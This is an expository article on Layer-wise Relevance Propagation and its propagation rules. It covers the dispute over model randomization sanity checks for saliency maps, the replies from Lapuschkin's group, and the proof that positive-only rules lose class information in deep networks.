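# Criticisms of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and the replies of Sebastian Lapuschkin's group

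## How Layer-wise Relevance Propagation assigns a prediction to pixels

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network. When a network labels a photograph "rooster", LRP gives each pixel a number for its contribution to that result, and software draws the numbers as a coloured image. Sebastian Bach, Alexander Binder, Grégoire Montavon, Frederick Klauschen, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Bach now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin.

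From 2018 on, critics argued that some versions of LRP produce convincing images that barely depend on what the network has learned. Overlapping teams wrote the replies, so each paper has to be credited separately. For example, Lapuschkin is the last author of Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, but he is not an author of Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a tutorial by three of the 2015 LRP paper's authors.

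LRP is an attribution method, meaning that it scores each input feature for its part in one prediction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the task formally in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network takes features $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and returns one score per class. The user picks a class, and the method returns one number per feature, $R_1, \dots, R_N$. These numbers form a heatmap (or saliency map) when drawn as an image, usually with red for features that raise the class's score and blue for features that lower it.

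Heatmaps can show that a network gets the right answer for the wrong reason. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, describes a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. A heatmap can expose this only if it reflects what the network computes, and critics question whether heatmaps from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation do.

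### The forward and the backward pass

A network computes its prediction layer by layer. Neuron $j$ receives a contribution $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ from each neuron $i$ below it, where $x_i$ is the lower neuron's activation and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. Neuron $j$ adds these contributions and a constant bias $b_j$ to get $z_j$, then applies an activation function. In many image networks this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero.

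After the network makes its prediction, LRP works backward from the output to the pixels. It sets the relevance of the chosen class's output neuron to that class's logit, the network's raw score before conversion to a probability, and sets the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. It then divides each neuron's relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that fed it, using a formula called the propagation rule. A lower neuron usually feeds many neurons above it, and its own relevance $R_i$ is the sum of the shares it gets from them.

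The guiding constraint is conservation. The shares that leave a neuron must add up to the relevance it had, so the total stays the same in every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_{\text{pixels}} R_p$$

Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit, which splits at every node but keeps the same total. In practice, some relevance never reaches the pixels. If the bias counts as part of $z_j$, it absorbs the fraction $b_j/z_j$ of the neuron's relevance.

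### The propagation rules

The basic rule, LRP-z (also LRP-0), divides relevance in proportion to each input's signed contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

When $z_j$ is close to zero, the fraction can become enormous. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$, at the price of absorbing some relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

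LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions as two separate pools. With $z_{ij}^+$ for the positive part of a contribution and $z_{ij}^-$ for the negative part,

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

The sign convention for β varies between papers. This form follows Montavon and colleagues, while Bach and colleagues add the two terms and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their β is the negative of this one. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the second pool and gives the positive-only rule (also called the z⁺ rule), which is the subject of most of the later controversy.

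The flat rule ignores contributions altogether and gives each of a neuron's $n_j$ inputs the same share:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j} R_j$$

Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe its use in the layers nearest the pixels, where it makes the heatmap coarser.

The choice of rule changes how much relevance each input receives. Suppose a neuron's three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1, its bias is zero, and its relevance is 4. LRP-z assigns the inputs 3/4, 2/4 and −1/4 of that relevance. The positive-only rule ignores the third input and assigns the other two 3/5 and 2/5. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two positive inputs share a relevance of 8, and the third input, the only negative one, receives −4.

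| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 4.8 | 3.2 | −4 | 4 |
| Flat | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4 |

An ε of 1 is far larger than anyone would use, but it makes the leak visible. The network is the same in every row, but the heatmap also depends on the rule, so the third input comes out as mildly harmful, irrelevant, very harmful, or as helpful as the others.

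Conservation cannot show which row is right, since every rule here except LRP-ε conserves the total exactly. Bach and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2015 with a counterexample that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Applied to the neuron above, it would give 2, 4/3 and 2/3, which adds up to 4 but makes the input that lowered the output appear to have raised it. They concluded that conservation guarantees neither a unique nor a meaningful result, and defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy.

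### The basic rule and the gradient

The gradient of the logit measures how fast the logit changes when each pixel changes slightly. Bach and colleagues distinguished LRP from derivatives and argued that the gradient at the input does not explain the prediction itself. An example from Ancona and colleagues illustrates the difference. A linear model predicts future capital from two investments as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient is far higher for the second investment (10 against 1.05), so the next dollar would add more there. But the first investment accounts for 105,000 dollars of the result and the second for 10,000. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives these figures, and this attribution method is called gradient × input.

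In ReLU networks, LRP-z turns out to be the same thing. Ancona and colleagues proved it in 2017 and credited earlier proofs from 2016, one of them by a team that included Müller. The argument goes down the network one layer at a time. At the output, the relevance is the logit, and the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1, so relevance equals activation times gradient there. Now assume that this holds in some layer, so that $R_j = x_j \cdot \partial f/\partial x_j$. Inserting this into the basic rule gives

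$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{x_j}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The ratio $x_j/z_j$ is a ReLU's output divided by its input, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. This is also the derivative of the ReLU, so the sum on the right is the chain rule and $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. The same holds in each lower layer, down to the pixels.

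The proof assumes that ε is negligible and that the denominator $z_j$ includes the bias. Under those conditions, the pixel scores add up to the logit only if all biases are zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing LRP code by setting the biases to zero and checking that sum. Spreading the bias's share over the inputs restores the sum, but the identity is then no longer exact. The identity also depends on the activation function. Sigmoid units have a nonzero output when their input is zero, so the ratio $x_j/z_j$ can become extremely large. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε then failed to give meaningful attributions.

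### Gradient shattering and the turn to positive contributions

So the basic rule inherits the problems of gradients, including a known one in deep networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built toy networks with a single input, a single output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changes like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looks like white noise, and knowing the derivative at one input hardly helps to predict the derivative at the next.

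Their theorem gives a correlation of $1/2^L$ between the gradients at two inputs for a neuron $L$ layers below the output. It assumes that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that two inputs jointly activate a quarter. Two inputs therefore share half of their active neurons in any layer, and the fraction of shared paths halves with every layer. After ten layers the correlation is below 0.001. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, slow the decay to about $1/\sqrt{L}$ when combined with suitable rescaling.

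These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease as training proceeds. The LRP literature nonetheless uses the term for trained networks whose LRP-z heatmaps look speckled. Shattering is a reasonable guess about the cause of the speckle, but the theorem does not cover trained networks.

The positive-only rule gives much less noisy images because it never subtracts, so large contributions of opposite sign cannot leave a small, erratic remainder. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. At the input (1.01, 1), gradient × input gives the first number all the relevance, 1.01, and the second none. At (1, 1.01), the scores swap. Applying the positive-only rule to the same network gives 0.51 and 0.50 in the first case and 0.50 and 0.51 in the second. This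 removes the jump, but the second number now gets about half the credit at (1.01, 1), where changing it slightly would not affect the output. Whether that is an error depends on what the explanation is meant to show, because the second number alone would have produced nearly the same output.

Montavon and colleagues reported that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow image network, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. They recommended the positive-only rule as the default for hidden layers, partly because the theory of Deep Taylor Decomposition supports it. Samek and colleagues still suggest it as a first choice for an unfamiliar ReLU network because it has no parameters to tune, but they add that it tends not to be selective enough on typical image classifiers.

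Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared LRP-z with the positive-only rule by measuring how much of the positive relevance falls inside the box around the labelled object, weighted for box size so that a uniform heatmap scores 1. On VGG-16, a deep network, with ImageNet photographs, LRP-z scored 1.35 and the positive-only rule 1.61. On the shallower CaffeNet, with Pascal VOC photographs, LRP-z scored 2.13 and the positive-only rule 1.49. They attributed the weakness of LRP-z on VGG-16 to depth, but the photographs differ too. Those in Pascal VOC often show several kinds of object, and LRP-αβ tends to mark all of them whichever class the user asks about. Practitioners later used different rules in different layers of the same network.

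Two other methods come up often in the debate. Guided Backpropagation backpropagates the gradient as usual but also sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU. Like LRP, it modifies backpropagation, but its scores do not add up to the prediction. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, often an all-black image, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.

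### What would make a heatmap right

Everyone wants a heatmap to reflect what the model computes, a property usually called faithfulness. Samek and colleagues require an explanation to highlight the features the model used, and concede that no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation exists. Class sensitivity, a narrower property, means that the heatmap changes when a different class is explained. In a clear example from the 2015 paper, LRP-z marked the blank space at the top of a handwritten 4 as strong evidence for "4" and as evidence against "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there.

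The occlusion test measures a heatmap's faithfulness. It removes the highest-scored region of the image, records the logit, then repeats this with the next region. The faster the logit falls, the better the heatmap. Bach and colleagues ran the first version on handwritten digits by flipping pixels between black and white. The score of the correct digit dropped sharply when they started with the highest-scored pixels and only slowly when they started with pixels scored near zero. They admitted that digits mildly favour their method, and that photographs raise the problem of what to put in place of a removed region. For example, a grey patch would hide a flower but barely change a grey road.

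The test's ranking of two methods can also change as more pixels are removed. On one digit, Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with a method that blanks out one pixel at a time and scores it by the change in output. The pixel-by-pixel scores produced the faster drop in output at first, but Integrated Gradients overtook them after about 20 pixels. Ancona and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the pixel-by-pixel method measures the effect of single pixels, while Integrated Gradients measures the effect of pixels acting together.

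Researchers use such tests because there is normally no correct heatmap to compare with. If a heatmap for "horse" lights up a corner of the photograph, the method may be wrong, or the network may be using a copyright tag there. People are poor judges of which is true, since they prefer heatmaps that match their own idea of a horse. Comparing the heatmap with an outline of the object is also unreliable, because pixels outside the object can matter. When Bach and colleagues reversed the highest-scored blank pixels around a 3, it turned into an 8.

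Language tasks offer a partial solution. Arras and colleagues had models choose between a singular and a plural verb, and treated the grammatical subject as the correct explanation. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens (words or pieces of words) in 37% of sentences for gradient × input, compared with 24% for random scores. A version of LRP adapted to language models reached 69%, and a newer variant, AttnLRP, reached 88%. A rival method did best on GPT-2 models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The benchmark also assumes that a model which picks the right verb uses the subject to do so.

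## The model randomization test and the dispute over what it measures

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Researchers can test this minimal requirement without a correct heatmap to compare with. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The model randomization test randomizes the network's weights layer by layer, from the layer nearest the output down, until every weight is random. At each step it compares the new heatmap with the one from the trained network. A variant randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. The second test permutes the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe may carry the label "shirt", and trains a new network until it predicts the permuted labels for more than 95% of the training images.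 This network has memorised its labels and does no better than chance on new images. If a heatmap looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain how images relate to labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 steps, and on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They ran the label test only on the small networks. They measured the similarity of the two heatmaps in four ways: rank correlation of the signed pixel scores, rank correlation of their absolute values, the structural similarity index (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images), and a comparison of edge directions.

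The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. GradCAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and gives a coarse heatmap. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the outputs of Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM, failed because their heatmaps hardly changed however many layers were random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, later reported a bug in the Guided Backpropagation code, but in their own runs the method's heatmaps also stayed identical when they randomized the last layer.

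Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Even GradCAM passes only on some measures, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as that of Guided Backpropagation.

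Adebayo and colleagues did not run LRP. Their paper covers it only through the proof that LRP-ε equals gradient × input in ReLU networks without biases, so at most the mixed result carries over to that one rule. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) nevertheless list LRP-ε as having passed the test and cite Adebayo and colleagues as the source.

The paper compares heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looks very similar to some heatmaps, especially those of Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance with a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active.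 In a uniform region the same ones are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes. Even a random filter therefore produces outlines. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

### Signs, black pixels and the choice of task

The first objection came from two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's team, which had reported a rank correlation near 1 on MNIST after randomization. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of them a score of exactly zero for any network, and these shared zeros inflate the correlation. When Sundararajan and Taly left them out, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Two random vectors multiplied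 by the same digit have a correlation of 0.42 on average, so the shared image could account for all of the remaining correlation. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero.

They concluded only that the experiment had failed to show that Integrated Gradients is untrustworthy. They also conceded that people look at pictures, not correlations. The full 2018 paper reports signed results as well, so the objection now mainly concerns how to interpret them. It helps defend LRP-z, which has the input as a factor just as gradient × input does, but not the positive-only rule, whose scores for a given prediction all have the same sign.

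Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input. On Inception, Integrated Gradients without this multiplication had about half the SSIM of the usual version after randomization. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, the scores from both versions changed almost completely. Each word enters the model as a long vector, and the scores along that vector largely cancel when added up, so the input leaves no visible outline. The same method can therefore look insensitive to randomization on photographs but sensitive to it on text.

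Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a broader problem with the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit just because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so similar heatmaps are weak evidence about the method. They built tasks in which a correct heatmap can't simply mark everything in the image. In one, each image held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In another, two photographs appeared side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the relevant object in these tasks and produced heatmaps that differed clearly from those of a random network, and the plain gradient did equally well.

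This shows that Guided Backpropagation responds to training, but not which layers it responds to. A random network differs from a trained one in every layer, so a method that ignored the last layers could still pass. Yona and Greenfeld kept the principle that an explanation must depend on the model, but suspected that the test is too weak to separate the existing methods.

### The reply from LRP's developers

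By 2020, Sixt and colleagues had run the model randomization test on LRP and found that the positive-only rule fails it and loses information from the later layers. Binder, Weber and colleagues replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. All six authors except Leander Weber had also co-written the 2015 LRP paper.

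Binder and colleagues start from a conflict between two tests. They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy, which removes texture but keeps the colours. The predicted probability fell substantially faster when Guided Backpropagation or one of several LRP variants scored the regions than when the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients did. Under model randomization, the ranking was roughly reversed. The LRP variants that did well in the occlusion test presumably do not include LRP-z, because it is equivalent to gradient × input.

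The conflict does not show which test is at fault. Binder and colleagues admitted that occlusion also has defects, such as feeding the network unnatural images. They based their case against the randomization test on four further arguments.

The first concerns the measure of similarity. SSIM compares patches at the same position in two heatmaps $A$ and $B$. It multiplies a factor for their means, which is 1 when the means are equal, by a factor $s$ for their patterns:

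$$s = \frac{C + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{C + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here $C$ is a small constant. Suppose the means are equal, both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01. A covariance of 0.5 gives an SSIM of 0.50, and a covariance of zero gives 0.005. A random number generator produces patches with zero covariance, so it gets a nearly perfect score even though its output explains nothing. Binder and colleagues proved that no heatmap can do better than this noise as long as the covariance is not negative. They derived similar results for rank correlation and squared distance. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which would help explain their good scores.

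The argument is sound but limited. Unlike a random number generator, a gradient gives the same heatmap every time for the same network and image, so its noise depends on the weights. The argument also explains only why noisy methods score well, so it doesn't justify a smooth heatmap that stays the same when the weights are randomized.

More recent experiments confirm that the test's result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a heatmap that still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomization. However, the rank correlation between the two heatmaps' patches was negative, and their top tenths overlapped barely more than by chance. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), two methods that score whole segments of an image kept an edge-direction correlation of about 0.86, while their rank correlation was low. The segments come from the image,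 so their borders stay the same when the network changes.

### What random upper layers leave in place

The other three arguments are about the network, not the measure. We can write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the still-trained lower part and $g$ is the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful heatmap should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, which keeps the two heatmaps alike.

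Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 by replacing all weights above layer 12 with five different sets of random weights. In the LRP heatmaps for a fish, a golf ball and a church, the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant, while the outlines of the fish and the ball stayed visible. The argument holds strictly only for pixels that $\phi$ ignores completely. To show that the lower layers respond little to the lake, Binder and colleagues applied LRP again, to the activations of layer 12. This is partly circular, because LRP's reliability is in dispute.

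Skip connections supply the next argument. A ResNet has one in every block. If random weights replace one layer inside a block, the block's input still gets past it, and the output splits approximately into a part that depends on the random weights and a part that does not:

$$\hat f(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

Randomizing one layer of ResNet-34 left the logits of the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with their original values and barely changed the LRP heatmap. Binder and colleagues split that heatmap by path and found that the part coming through the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the part from the randomized layer was very different. LRP is right in this case, because a network that still computes much the same thing should get much the same explanation. But this case randomizes only one layer of a trained network. The main version of the test starts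 by randomizing the final layer, which no skip connection bypasses.

The last argument covers any ReLU network. Suppose that a neuron with random weights has two groups of inputs, and every activation in the large group $X_L$ is at least $K$ times every activation in the small group $X_S$. How likely is it that the small group contributes more? Theorem 2 of the paper gives the answer as the tail of a Cauchy distribution. The proof establishes something slightly different from the theorem's wording, namely an upper bound, and only for cases where the large group's total contribution is positive:

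$$P \le \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

With $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, the bound is about 3%. If the weaker group has a hundred times as many members, $\gamma$ is 10 and the bound rises to 25%, so having more members can make up for weaker contributions. The theorem's title refers to average contributions, but the theorem itself is about sums. For averages, $\gamma$ is replaced by its reciprocal, and the bound in the second example is only 0.3%. Binder and colleagues also estimated the bound from the activations of their three networks and found mostly low probabilities.

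Strong activations therefore tend to make the largest contributions even when the weights above them are random. Many methods assign more relevance to larger contributions, so the same regions stay bright. This is a good reason not to expect a completely new heatmap. However, the theorem covers only a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues don't give a figure for how much a faithful heatmap should change in a whole network. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a particular LRP heatmap changes by the right amount or far too little.

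### A yes-or-no check

Binder and colleagues accepted that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation, but wrote that the similarity score "should only be used as a binary test". In their preprint, they objected only to using the score to compare methods that pass the test. In the published version, they wrote that it should not be used to distinguish between methods at all.

This is a large concession, because Adebayo and colleagues had also presented their tests as a way to rule methods out, not to rank them. The two sides still disagree about how much an explanation must change to pass. If any visible change is enough, almost every method passes, and so does random noise.

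Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers and treats a larger change in the explanation as a better result, a use that Binder and colleagues warned against. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites their objections and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. It finds that the deeper one LRP variant's split point lies in the network, the more stable the variant is when the final layers are randomized. It attributes this to the final weights having little influence on the propagated relevance.

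### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. Lapuschkin and Marina Höhne are the other two authors. Their smooth version deals with noise. It adds random noise to the image $N$ times, averages the heatmaps of the trained network ($e_i$) and of the randomized one ($\hat e_i$), and only then compares them with a similarity measure $\rho$, here SSIM:

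$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat e_i\right)$$

Judging by these SSIM figures, noise explains some of the difference between the methods, but most of it remains after averaging. With $N = 50$, the SSIM of gradient methods rose strongly, while that of Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP hardly changed. The largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If noise were the main reason for the gradient methods' good scores, averaging should have removed most of their lead.

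Hedström and colleagues ran this version from the bottom layer up, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, so that strong activations from trained lower layers could not survive. In a separate comparison without the averaging, the heatmaps of all methods, including positive-only LRP and Guided Backpropagation, changed more in this order than from the top down. In both orders the network's accuracy fell to chance after the first randomization step, which weakens the suggestion that heatmaps persist because the network still works much as before. Bottom-up order also tests something different, because a heatmap that depended only on the lower layers would change at the first step and seem faithful, even though it contained nothing from the layers that distinguish the classes.

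The second revision drops the pairwise comparison. It sorts the pixel scores of a heatmap into $B = 100$ bins, takes $p_i$ as the fraction of pixels in bin $i$, and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is higher when the scores are more evenly spread over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy once the whole network is random:

$$q_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

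This version of the test scores a heatmap by the relative increase in its entropy when the network is randomized, so a rise from 3.0 to 3.6 scores 0.2. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful heatmap should become less orderly. This scoring changed the ranking of methods, moving Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. No method scored best on every task.

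Hedström and colleagues included random heatmaps as a control that should rank last. The random heatmaps usually ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings they still narrowly beat LRP-ε, GradCAM or SmoothGrad. Another weakness of the formula is that entropy depends on how many pixels have each score but not on where those pixels are, so the high scores could move from the bird to the sky without changing the result.

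To compare the tests themselves, they computed a reliability score between 0 and 1. A reliable test should give stable scores and rankings when slight noise disturbs the images or the weights, but these should change when the disturbance is severe. They computed the score for four groups of attribution methods on each of four combinations of network and dataset. The table shows the average over the four groups.

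| Network and dataset | Original test | Smooth version | Entropy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

A revised test came first in all 16 individual comparisons, but usually by a small margin. The gain is clearest on MNIST, the easiest dataset. On ImageNet the averages differ by at most 0.02, while the standard deviations of the individual scores range from 0.02 to 0.06. Hedström and colleagues acknowledged that not all differences are significant. They also reported that the explanations from every method they tested changed to some degree, so every method passes the yes-or-no check, although all scored poorly in absolute terms.

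### The developers' stake

LRP's developers had an interest in weakening a test on which LRP did badly. They compared it with occlusion, a test that their own 2015 paper had introduced. The reliability score comes from an earlier paper that Lapuschkin and Samek co-wrote with Hedström.

None of this makes the mathematics wrong, and anyone can check from the formula that noise earns a low SSIM. Yona and Greenfeld, who were not defending LRP, had already doubted that the test could separate methods. Hedström and colleagues also published results unfavourable to LRP, such as the narrow effect of averaging and the random heatmaps that outrank LRP-ε. Their interest matters more because of what they left untested. Neither revised test randomizes the top layers while keeping the lower ones intact, the condition under which positive-only LRP had failed.

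## Why positive-only rules lose information from later layers, and whether mixed rules repair this

The last layers of an image classifier turn shared features into separate scores for "Persian cat" and "spaniel". A heatmap that does not depend on these layers cannot explain why the network chose one over the other. In 2020 Sixt and colleagues proved, without using random weights, that the positive-only rule tends towards this failure as networks get deeper.

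### The rank-1 theorem

For a given image, each step of the backward pass multiplies the relevance by a matrix. Column $j$ of this matrix holds the shares that neuron $j$ passes to the neurons below it. Under the positive-only rule the entries are

$$Z^+_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}$$

and the relevance of the pixels is a product over all $n$ layers,

$$r^{(0)} = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r^{(n)}$$

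where $r^{(n)}$ contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. No entry of any matrix is negative. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, a fixed pattern $c$ times a single number. The choice of class affects only that number, and it disappears when software scales the heatmap for display.

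The proof uses the angles between the columns of the matrix product. Each additional layer replaces the columns with weighted sums of the old ones, with weights that are never negative. These sums lie between the old columns, so the largest angle between columns can shrink but not grow.

The theorem requires matrices of bounded size that approach a limit. That limit may have no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when the two neurons they represent share no inputs. Sixt and colleagues state that dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron below, meet these conditions. Convolutional neurons take input from only a small patch of the layer below, so distant ones share no inputs. Convergence happens separately at each location with 1 × 1 kernels, and with overlapping kernels it spreads across the image more slowly than in dense layers.

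An example with two neurons per layer makes the effect visible. Compare the matrices

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column in both matrices adds up to 1, so both conserve relevance. The vector (1, 0) stands for explaining one class and (0, 1) for explaining the other.

| Matrix and number of layers | Result from (1, 0) | Result from (0, 1) | Difference in first entry |
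|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, one layer | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| $A$, five layers | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) | 0.00032 |
| $B$, one layer | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 2 |
| $B$, five layers | (16.5, −15.5) | (−15.5, 16.5) | 32 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to a fifth with $A$ and doubles it with $B$. Negative relevance keeps the scores for the two classes distinct, but individual scores become much larger than their total of 1.

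But negative entries don't guarantee that information from later layers is kept. If $B$ starts from (0.7, 0.3) instead, the result after five layers is (6.9, −5.9). After scaling, this is almost the same pattern as (16.5, −15.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.999. A matrix with negative entries can also have one dominant direction that most starting vectors move towards as it is applied repeatedly.

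### Random classes and random relevance

The theorem is about an infinite product, but real networks have perhaps a few dozen layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the convergence on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They used 200 validation images.

In one experiment they compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, without changing the trained network. The SSIM between the two heatmaps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On VGG-16, the positive-only heatmaps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

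In another experiment, which did not use classes, Sixt and colleagues put random relevance vectors into an upper layer, propagated them down, and measured the cosine similarity between the results. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-z and DeepLIFT, although LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even in the six-layer network, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999. In convolutional layers, they compared the vectors separately at each location, so this measure can miss differences in how much relevance each location receives.

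LRP-z avoids this convergence because it is equivalent to gradient × input, and the gradient does not converge in this way. DeepLIFT explains the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference input, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but each can contribute to the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked these contributions, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they changed only the feature they thought prevented convergence.

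The proof covers fewer methods than the experiments do. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 has negative entries in its propagation matrices, so its convergence is shown only by experiment. Guided Backpropagation has a nonlinear backward pass, and Sixt and colleagues attribute its failure to a different mechanism.

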